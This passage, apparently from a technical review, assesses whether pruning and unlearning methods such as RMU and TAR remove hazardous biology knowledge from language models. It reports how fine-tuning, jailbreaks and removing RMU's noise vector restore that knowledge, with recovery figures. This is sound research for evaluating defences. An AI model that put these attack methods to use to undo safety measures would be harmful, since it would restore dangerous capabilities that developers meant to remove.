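Whether fine-tuning can bring a pruned neuron back depends on which of its weights the developer set to zero. Take the feed-forward layer from earlier, with $h_i=\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $y=\sum_i h_i v_i$ for the layer's output. Let $g=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial y$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradients for the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights are

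$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i}=h_i\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}=(g\cdot v_i)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x .$$

Suppose pruning has set both $w_i$ and $v_i$ to zero, and $\sigma(0)=0$, as it does for the activation functions in most language models. Then $h_i=\sigma(0)=0$, so the first gradient is zero, and the second is zero because $v_i=0$. This holds for every token in every dataset, so no training step changes either weight. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights a little at each step, also leaves them at zero.

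The picture changes if only the outgoing weights are zero. The neuron is then still active on the same text as before, and after one step on a single token its outgoing weights become

$$v_i=-\eta\,h_i\,g ,$$

which is not zero. From the next step on, the incoming weights can change as well. A virology neuron pruned this way keeps its whole pattern for recognising virology, and training only has to rebuild the link from that pattern to the output.

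| Weights that pruning sets to zero | Gradient on outgoing weights | Gradient on incoming weights | Can fine-tuning revive the neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming and outgoing | Zero | Zero | No |
| Outgoing only | Non-zero when the neuron is active | Zero at first, then non-zero | Yes |
| Incoming only | Zero at first, then non-zero | Non-zero if $\sigma'(0)\neq 0$ | Usually |

In the last case, the outcome depends on the activation function. Software normally treats ReLU's slope at zero as zero, which leaves the neuron stuck, but smoother functions such as GELU have a slope of one half there, so the neuron can train again.

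*GradMax* (2022), a method for adding neurons to a network during training, deliberately starts each new neuron half-zeroed. It sets the weights on one side of the neuron to zero and chooses those on the other side to make the new gradients as large as possible. The method therefore starts neurons in a state that a developer pruning a model would regard as a half-finished removal.

A leftover bias can also spoil the removal. Many models add a constant $b_i$ to $w_i\cdot x$ before applying $\sigma$. If pruning zeroes the weights but leaves a positive bias, the neuron has a constant activation of $\sigma(b_i)$, and its outgoing weights can grow again. Anyone with the model file can also overwrite the zeros, but a neuron restarted from random numbers contains nothing the old one had learned.

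Pochinkov and Schoots zero both the incoming and outgoing weights, so ordinary fine-tuning would not revive the neurons they prune. Any recovery would have to come from the surviving neurons, and the first gradient above suggests that the most active ones would change most. The outgoing weights of a surviving neuron $j$ move by $-\eta h_j g$, in proportion to its activation $h_j$. If one neuron has an activation of 0.8 on a virology passage and another has 0.1, training on that passage moves the first neuron's outgoing weights eight times as far. So a neuron that already responds to related text will tend to take over more of what the pruned neurons did, which would explain the priming that Lo and colleagues suspected.

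That explanation fits the researchers' results, but they didn't test it, and the derivation applies only loosely to their models. They report setting the selected neurons' weights to zero but don't specify whether these were the incoming or outgoing weights. Their numbering of neurons also suggests that they pruned single positions in the vectors that pass between layers, not feed-forward neurons.

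### Repair without any training

The backup parts mentioned earlier can make up for a deletion before anyone retrains the model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts, found that when the researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one had more effect on the answer. The later layer responded differently because its input had changed.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and found the same repair across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot between prompts, overshooting on some.

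They identified two mechanisms. The first is the last normalisation step, which rescales the final vector to a standard size before the model picks a token. If removing a head shrinks that vector from 10 units to 8, the step scales up everything left in it by a further 25%, including the output of any other head that contributes to the same answer. The second is a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. They cancel less once the head is gone, which offsets part of the loss.

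Because of this, a small drop in biology scores after pruning doesn't show that the deleted part was unimportant. It also makes it harder to choose what to delete. *The Hydra Effect* warns that ranking components by their total effect on the output gives a misleading picture of the intact network, because the measured effect includes compensation by other components. Both studies removed attention components, and feed-forward neurons may behave differently.

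### Deleting neurons from larger models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, used much larger models than Lo and colleagues did. These were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters that its developers had specialised for mathematics or code. They removed the chosen feed-forward neurons from the weight matrices entirely, so there were no zeroed weights that further training could restore. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. The table shows the results of deleting about 35% of the neurons. The maths scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers, and the code scores are the percentage of programs that passed their tests.

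| Model | Original | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 44% |
| Maths, 1.5B | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 | 47% |
| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 59% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 43% |

All four models recovered only about half of what they had lost, whereas DistilBERT recovered nearly everything. Solving maths problems is harder than labelling names, and Siam and colleagues fine-tuned for only two epochs, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

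They also had a different goal, which was to make models smaller without losing skill at a task, so they deleted the neurons that mattered least to it. When they instead removed around 10% of the neurons most specific to the task, performance collapsed completely. A developer who wants to remove biology knowledge would target the neurons most specific to biology, but the recovery figures all come from models that lost their least important neurons.

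Some of the recovery probably came from the models being able to finish their answers again, rather than from regained maths or coding ability. After the 35% cut, nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter maths model's replies fell into loops or failed to stop, though a reply still counted as correct if the right answer came before the loop. Fine-tuning reduced these failures to 18%, and in the small code model they fell from 92% to 1.5%. A biology score could also rise after fine-tuning because the model can finish its answers again.

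### Harmful replies with and without the knowledge behind them

Pruning whole neurons may be too coarse. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that zeroing individual weights worked "dramatically better" than zeroing neurons that were active on the forget task and quiet on the retain task. Gradients were even better for finding what to change. Orgad and colleagues, whose scores for harmful replies rely on gradients, also fine-tuned their pruned models.

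Pruning cut the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.55 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, under a jailbreak that supplies the opening of a compliant reply. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples "largely" restored the harmful output according to the paper's main text, but only "partially" according to an appendix. The difference comes mostly from how the output was scored.

An automatic classifier gave the restored replies fairly high scores, but Orgad and colleagues read them and found that many had the form of a harmful answer but little content. They therefore had another language model rate how useful each reply would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models' replies had a median rating of 9 in all three cases. The pruned models' replies were rated lower, with many more between 1 and 4.

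The paired examples show how badly the classifier could go wrong. Asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama model produced a full specification, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. The classifier scored these responses 0.95 and 0.81. Asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, the unpruned model wrote one and the pruned model condemned the genocide, yet the classifier scored the condemnation higher, 0.47 against 0.36. An evaluator relying on that classifier alone would have concluded that the pruning gave very little protection against fine-tuning.

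Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning removed the ability to produce harmful answers but left the underlying knowledge in place. This is probably mostly right, because a small set of examples can't teach a model the answers to a wide range of other requests, so any useful information in the restored replies must already have been in the weights. The pruned models also did nearly as well as the originals on general trivia, with accuracy falling from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

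The reason the restored answers were worse is less clear. The fine-tuning may have been too short for the model to relearn how to use its remaining knowledge in answers. The pruning may have erased some of the knowledge. Or it may have made these replies less coherent in general, as it did in the Qwen model before fine-tuning, where coherence on harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75. The results cover only one amount of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether more would have closed the gap.

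The weights behind harmful replies were also spread widely across layers. Pruning weights within five to seven neighbouring layers was enough to disable refusals. For harmful replies in Llama, pruning within eight neighbouring layers lowered the harmfulness score from 0.67 to only 0.61 at best among the groups the search tried, while pruning across the whole model lowered it to 0.35 under the same attack. If many layers contribute to a behaviour, fine-tuning probably has many places to rebuild it.

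Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, also pruned behaviour rather than knowledge. Pruning reduced the share of unsafe replies from Mistral-7B from 22.8% to 1.2%, but doubled its refusals of harmless requests to 46%. The pruned model's loss on the text of unsafe prompts was almost the same as before, which suggests that it understood them equally well. Pruning mainly changed the start of the reply, making an unsafe first token much less likely. Si and colleagues then attacked the model with four kinds of jailbreak prompt but did not fine-tune it. Fine-tuning would be expected to reverse a change concentrated in the first few tokens.

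### Why biology could turn out differently

Labelling place names is a single skill that also applies to names the model has never seen, whereas knowledge of biology includes thousands of separate facts. If pruning destroyed a fact about one virus, fine-tuning on papers about another would not restore it, however well the surviving neurons adapted. On this view, the results with place names overstate how easily fine-tuning would restore pruned knowledge of biology.

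Facts may also be much harder to remove. In Orgad and colleagues' control experiment on factual knowledge, all three models' ability to produce harmful replies fell roughly in step with their accuracy on trivia questions. These two abilities have little to do with each other, so the pruning evidently damaged something both relied on. Pruning biology could cause the same problem, and fine-tuning that repaired this shared damage would then raise the biology score even if it restored no biology knowledge.

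It is also unsafe to extrapolate from small models. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful replies from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, though general ability fell significantly, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. DistilBERT is more than twenty times smaller than the smallest of these models.

None of these studies pruned hazardous biology knowledge from a model and then retrained it. To find out whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge, someone would have to zero the incoming and outgoing weights of the chosen neurons, then run Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts, with a never-trained control.

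## Overwriting biology knowledge with RMU, and how much returns

Nobody has yet run such a test on pruned biology knowledge, but Deeb and Roger have run it on unlearning methods, which usually overwrite weights instead of deleting them. The best-known unlearning method for biology is RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU is still a standard point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, compares a newer method with it and still measures forgetting by accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

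### How RMU works

RMU is a short round of fine-tuning with an unusual loss that depends only on the vectors one layer passes to the next, not on the model's predictions.

The developer picks a layer, usually an early one, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. They also draw a random direction $u$, a vector of length 1, and leave it unchanged throughout. Write $h(t)$ for the vector that comes out of the chosen layer at token $t$ in the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ for the same vector in the frozen copy. On a biology passage of $n$ tokens, the loss is

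$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2 ,$$

where $c$ sets the length of the target vector. This loss reaches zero only when the layer produces the same vector, $c\,u$, at every token of every biology passage. The vector would then contain nothing about what the passage said.

On ordinary text the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2 ,$$

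which stays at zero as long as the layer produces its original vectors. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two, averaged over many passages:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} .$$

For their smallest model, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200, so even small changes to the vectors for ordinary text add a lot to the loss. Both terms stay low only if the early layers distinguish biology from other text and scramble only the biology vectors.

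Li and colleagues found that the scrambling works because it makes the vectors very long, which later layers cannot process. Normalisation probably explains part of this, since each layer rescales the incoming vector to a standard size before using it. Suppose the informative part of a vector has length 10, and RMU adds a random part of length 100 at right angles to it. The whole vector is now about 100.5 long, so after rescaling, the informative part is about a tenth as long as it would be without the random part.

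The direction of the added vector hardly matters. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed the vectors towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because of the length of the vectors, so in RMU they replaced the novice direction with a random one and got the same performance.

RMU also changes very little of the network. Li and colleagues trained only the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it, which in the 32-layer Zephyr-7B means three layers near the start. The weights in every later layer stay the same, so any facts about viruses stored there remain. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

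### The scores after unlearning

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, using biology papers from PubMed as the forget set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. College biology and virology are MMLU subjects.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
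| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

This was a striking result for 2024, because scores on hazardous biology fell nearly to the level of guessing while general knowledge scores fell by only 1 or 2 points. Zephyr's score on hazardous chemistry, which the researchers had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%. The researchers also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its WMDP-Bio score both before and after unlearning.

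In the virology column, two of the three models score at about chance after RMU, even though MMLU's virology questions are introductory. The MMLU average obscures this drop. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set, which gave the model no signal about which biology to keep. They had also assembled a retain set of harmless biology papers, but RMU worked better without it because training on text so similar to the forget set tended to restore the removed knowledge.

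One method compared with RMU, Selective Synaptic Dampening, is close to pruning. It shrinks parameters that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. It lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score by 13.5 points and its MMLU score by 17.4, so it harmed general knowledge more than hazardous biology knowledge. Its inventors designed it for image classifiers, and a better adaptation to language models might do better. Still, it is a rare direct attempt to weaken selected biology weights in a language model.

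Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' internal vectors. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers then ran an automated jailbreak, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. It worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. That experiment used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless wrote on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

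An appendix to the paper contradicts this. Li and colleagues used RMU to unlearn cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity texts they had used as the forget set, and its performance recovered. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from models with public weights. They designed it for closed models, whose providers can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model.

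They didn't repeat this experiment with biology, and since the fine-tuning may have taught the knowledge again, it can't show whether any had survived.

### Noise on top of intact knowledge

If RMU mainly adds noise, removing the noise should bring some of the knowledge back without further training. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tested this on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues. They found that on hazardous questions, the model's internal vectors suddenly become much longer at the point RMU targeted. When they prevented the model from adding the extra vector, it wrote coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of the lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio, which is about 23 of the 32.5 points lost in the table above.

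This also explains why the linear probes had found almost nothing. Deeb and Roger point out that probes detect information in a model's activations, not in its weights. When noise overwhelms the vectors early on, the later layers never get the input they need to retrieve a fact, so a probe can't detect it.

The remaining 29% might be knowledge that RMU actually removed. Arditi and Chughtai note that the code changes only the outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons. A neuron that responded to biology text therefore still does, but it now adds noise, and the useful information it used to add may be lost. Their early experiments on this idea were inconclusive. The repaired model's text also differed from the original's. When asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the original model named one, while the repaired model replied fluently that none was known.

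Arditi and Chughtai spent only a few days on the project and examined one model, but their result led one of the WMDP researchers to ask in a reply whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Unlike Arditi and Chughtai's intervention, which was specific to RMU, Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts applies to any unlearning method, including those whose inner workings nobody understands.

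The researchers used four sets of facts, each with 785 questions split into five equal parts. For each set, they unlearned all five parts, retrained the model on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). They did this twice, holding out a different part each time, so they estimate that the results could be off by up to about 5.5 points.

| Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery on the held-out part |
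|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| MMLU questions | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Filtered WMDP questions | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Random birth years of invented people | Later fine-tuning | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two methods |

The percentages are relative to the original model after the same retraining. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Besides RMU, Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They counted only versions that had lost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on the knowledge it should keep.

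They also had GPT-4o rewrite each question as plain sentences, ran unlearning on those sentences, and then used the multiple-choice versions for retraining and testing. This way, a method could not pass by blocking a particular type of question.

The argument that the model still had the knowledge is that retraining could not have taught it the held-out facts. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. For the MMLU questions, Deeb and Roger split the data by groups of subjects, so they retrained the model on some fields and tested it on another. At most, the retraining can teach the model to try to answer again.

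An arbitrary date has not been fully removed if a little retraining lets the model work it out from the knowledge that remains. In that case the weights still contain the date in another form, and someone with the weights can get it out. This answers the possible objection that a model could recover the date this way even after a perfect removal.

A better objection is that the retraining could teach the model how to take the test. For instance, a model that learned from the retraining questions to pick the longest option would score well above 25% on held-out biology questions without knowing any biology. The never-trained control, which reached 31.2%, would not reveal this, because its options were birth years, which are all the same length. But the objection can't explain the main result, because the options for the 20th-century events were also years, and those facts came back just as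 well.

Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released in the same way, and it too regained most of its lost accuracy, so it is unlikely that their own application of RMU was flawed. Making the unlearning stronger did not help either. In one experiment with the event dates, they weakened RMU's retain term until the model scored only 25% on knowledge it was meant to keep. Its accuracy on the held-out dates was still high after retraining, so RMU had badly damaged the model without removing the dates.

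Deeb and Roger combined biology and cybersecurity questions in their WMDP results and did not report biology separately. Their filter removed about three-quarters of the original 3,260 questions to avoid overlaps. The results are therefore good evidence about the methods, but they do not measure precisely how much biology knowledge comes back.

### The birthdays that did not come back

In the first version of the paper, retraining also recovered the invented birthdays. After a reviewer for the ICLR conference asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments. Retraining then failed to recover most of the birthdays after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but recovery after RMU remained high.

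A recovery below 35% is about what we would expect here if the knowledge had truly been erased. If the original model answered nearly every birthday question correctly, the never-trained control's best score of 31.2% would count as a recovery of a little over 31%. Deeb and Roger reported the best result from many training runs, which probably explains most of the difference between 31.2% and guessing.

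This failure also makes the test more credible, because it shows that retraining doesn't restore everything. In their earlier stress test, Deeb and Roger had frozen the layers that contained the birthdays, so gradient difference hid the birthdays without erasing them. When gradient difference could change every layer, retraining did not bring the birthdays back. RMU works on only a few layers even when none are frozen, which may be why retraining restored the birthdays after RMU in both versions of the experiment.

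But gradient difference could also change every layer in the experiments on pretraining knowledge, where at least 88% came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts only superficially, so further training can easily remove them. Pretraining may spread a fact more widely, since it often appears in many different documents.

Alternatively, birth years may be easy to erase because they are random and unconnected to anything else the model knows, although the exact years of historical events are almost as arbitrary and those came back. Separating the two explanations would require putting invented facts into the pretraining data, which nobody in this debate has done.

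This matters for reading other studies, whichever explanation is right. Researchers often teach a model invented facts, unlearn them and check whether they are gone, because this takes few resources and they know exactly what the model learned. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests can overestimate how well unlearning works, although their evidence comes from a single dataset. Current models learned their biology mainly in pretraining, so the top three rows of the table are a better guide to that knowledge than the birthdays.

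### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

Other researchers have restored knowledge with much less training on relevant data. Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo much of the unlearning. Doshi and Stickland recovered knowledge even by training on unrelated data.

A replication published in August 2026 used fine-tuning data even less related to biology, the school-level maths word problems in GSM8K. The models were six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which other groups had unlearned WMDP-Bio, each with a different method. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

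| Method | WMDP-Bio | Share of loss regained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 61% | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 48% | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 37% | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 14% | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 59% | 24.9 → 54.7 |

NPO trains the model to treat text from the forget set as a bad answer, and IDK-AP trains it to say it doesn't know. The two ILU versions add a term meant to make unlearning withstand later training.

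All six biology scores rose, but the author counts only five as possible recoveries. The exception is the version with gradient difference, which had scored at chance on MMLU as well, and whose MMLU score more than doubled. The maths training had evidently restored the model's general ability, and its biology score rose as part of that.

The RMU result is the clearest. The model regained 92% of what it had lost on WMDP-Bio while its MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the recovery. Nor could the model have relearned virology from the fine-tuning data, which was school mathematics. The result also suggests that not all of the 29% that Arditi and Chughtai could not recover in Zephyr was erased, although the two experiments used different models.

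It is less obvious why mathematics should have this effect. RMU protects the model's behaviour on its retain set, which was Wikipedia text in the original version. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that maths problems are different enough from Wikipedia text to trigger some of the noise too. Training the model to solve them would then reward reducing that noise.

The small gain for IDK-AP does not make it a success, because the model had already lost much of its general knowledge and fine-tuning on biology might restore far more than fine-tuning on maths did.

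The author also checked whether the unlearned models were only refusing to answer. Only ILU-RMU allowed a clean test. Disabling refusals cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero, but its WMDP-Bio score did not improve. So at least in that model, unlearning hides knowledge by some means other than refusal.

### What a multiple-choice score counts as recovery

In most of these experiments, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. It doesn't use any text the model generates. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.04%, the other three letters 0.01% each, and line breaks the remaining 99.93%. If A is right, the program records a correct answer, even though the model would almost always respond to the question with a line break instead of a letter.

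This happened in the August 2026 replication, where the NPO and NPO-ILU models produced incoherent text whatever the question, yet scored 49.3% and 44.3% after the maths training. NPO-ILU's score is close to the 42% that a model could get by always picking the longest option, so it may reflect no biology knowledge. The same is true of IDK-AP's 40.4%, but not of RMU's 69.5%.

To find out what explained the scores, the author had two models write out their reasoning and sorted the replies by hand. Most of the replies came from another experiment in the same study, which repeated Arditi and Chughtai's intervention on Llama and recovered 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU. A smaller check after the maths training showed a similar pattern.

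| Answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text gives no support | Reasoning contradicts the answer or makes no sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, wrong before and right after | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right both times | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, wrong before and right after | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right both times | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, but even on questions these models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the replies had sound reasoning. In the original Llama model, about 7% of replies were contradictory. So a good part of the nonsense comes from the damage unlearning did to the models' writing, which would be there whether or not any knowledge had returned, and the low share of genuine answers is not a strong reason to discount the recovery. The samples were also small, and one person sorted the replies.

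The scores after fine-tuning overstate recovery for someone who wants help with a biology problem, because a correct answer letter followed by contradictory reasoning is nearly useless to them. Deeb and Roger's 88% has the same limitation, since they also measured it with multiple-choice questions.

A preference for the right letter matters to a developer checking whether the biology has left the weights, even when the model can't write a sentence. A model can't favour correct answers on hundreds of questions by luck, so once the developer has ruled out cues such as option length, the preference must come from knowledge that the removal left behind. More fine-tuning might then restore the model's ability to put that knowledge into words.

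## Unlearning methods built to withstand fine-tuning

Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, so its failure under fine-tuning was not very surprising. It is harder to tell whether developers can make a removal last if they plan for fine-tuning from the start. Researchers have tried training the model against simulated attacks, moving its weights far from their original values, looking for flat regions of the loss, and choosing more carefully which internal directions to change.

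### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) in 2024. It starts with ordinary unlearning by a method much like RMU. The developer then simulates an attacker over and over. In each round they fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text, see how well the copy does, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have worked less well. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, a simplified version of the training objective is

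$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(A(\theta))\big],$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are, and $\lambda$ sets how much resistance counts against ordinary performance.

TAR's developers claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and they tested it against 28 "adversaries". *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on one biology dataset with different settings, and that the headline result was an average across all 28. An attacker can try several set-ups and keep the best model, so the average is weak evidence of security.

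Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the public TAR model with the original code, five times each, changing only the random seed. TAR's developers had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the third as reaching about 45% on WMDP-Bio. Those figures fell within the range of the reruns. But the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before unlearning, so five attempts were enough to break the defence.

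Qi and colleagues also found out roughly why TAR had seemed to work. In the failed attacks, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply, which probably damaged the model too much for it to recover. When they kept the early steps stable, fine-tuning consistently restored the biology score. TAR's training rewards anything that makes the simulated attacks fail, and an unstable start does that without removing any biology knowledge.

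Fine-tuning on the retain set, biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, also restored most of the score. Even without fine-tuning, an earlier version of the TAR model went from chance to above 45% accuracy when the questions were put in Llama's usual chat format and the answers were read from the model's full replies. The later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

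### Photographs that come back

It is hard to say exactly what a language model should know after unlearning, and training a control model without the data to be forgotten usually takes too much compute. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues avoided both problems by using small image classifiers. They trained one on 50,000 labelled pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes.

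The researchers chose 500 pictures of unusual aeroplanes to remove, because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture. A control model trained from scratch without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly, so a perfect removal should also leave accuracy near 50%. Several unlearning methods came close. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on only the remaining pictures, and for some methods accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes jumped to nearly 100%, while the control stayed near 50%.

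The recovery is strong evidence that the information was still hidden in the model. Recovery was weaker with new pictures than with ones from the model's original training, so familiar data seem to help bring back the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues also added TAR as a second stage after other unlearning methods, but it gave no extra resistance.

The best predictor of resistance to fine-tuning was how far unlearning moved the weights, measured as the straight-line distance $\lVert\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}}\rVert$. The most vulnerable methods barely moved them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built methods that increase this distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training it on the retain set, while another includes distance in the training objective. Both resisted fine-tuning much better than existing methods, but the most resistant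 models were also the least accurate on new pictures.

If distance matters in language models too, precise pruning is at a disadvantage because it moves the model very little. Setting a random fraction $p$ of the weights to zero moves the model by about $\sqrt{p}$ times the length of its weight vector. Pruning 20% of the weights at random, one of the study's baselines, moves it by about 45% of that length. Orgad and colleagues pruned at most 0.001% of the weights, which would move the model by about 0.3% if those weights were of average size. They found that fine-tuning largely restored the harmful replies, which fits this pattern but is weak evidence because it is only one case.

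Distance may also be partly a side effect of retraining, because a model that is given a lot of noise and then trained at length on the retain set is some way towards being retrained from scratch. This was practical here because the retain set was the rest of a small dataset, and the researchers could train on it 100 times over. For a language model, the equivalent retain set would be most of its pretraining data.

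### Flat regions and the speed of fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware unlearning, which looks for weights where the loss on the forget set is high and stays high nearby. In simplified form, the developer solves

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is any small change to the weights, up to size $\rho$. For a small $\rho$, the inner minimum is roughly $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)-\rho\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert$, so the method favours places where the gradient is small. Fine-tuning follows the gradient, and on a plateau its first steps should achieve little.

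Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a different paper from the BERT-Tiny study, doubt that either flatness or distance will help much. They start from a standard result in optimisation. To guarantee that the gradient falls below $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs a number of steps on the order of

$$\left(\frac{L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert}{\epsilon}\right)^2,$$

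where $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss and $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$ is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. They argue that this distance is inherently small in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model already starts close to good solutions for most tasks, and that earlier attempts to increase it did not work. Flattening the loss lowers $L$, which lets the attacker take bigger steps. On the one-dimensional loss $\tfrac12Lx^2$, for example, a step of size $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta L)x$, which shrinks only if $\eta<2/L$. Halving the curvature doubles the largest step that works.

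They also fine-tuned publicly available unlearned models at five learning rates and counted the steps until each scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The last section introduced most of the methods in their table. ELM steers the model towards harmless text on the forgotten topic, RR and RepNoise disrupt the model's internal vectors, and SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. The step counts are averages over three runs at whichever learning rate gave the fastest recovery.

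| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Steps to pass 60%, fastest setting | Final score, gentlest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 | 60.7% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 | 55.8% |
| RR | 25.1% | 23 | 59.5% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 46.8% |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 30 | 49.9% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 50.6% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 27.5% | 43 | 45.6% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 50 | 44.4% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 30.7% |
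| Biology filtered out of pretraining | 40.8% | 126 | Not reported |
| Unmodified Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 10 | 60.7% |

TAR slows the attacker down. Recovering the knowledge took 66 steps of fine-tuning, almost three times as many as with RMU, and the model recovered hardly any of it at the gentlest setting. But 66 steps is far fewer than 5,000, and an attacker would not choose the gentlest setting. The sharpness-aware version of NPO took 43 steps against 40 for plain NPO, a difference well within the variation between runs.

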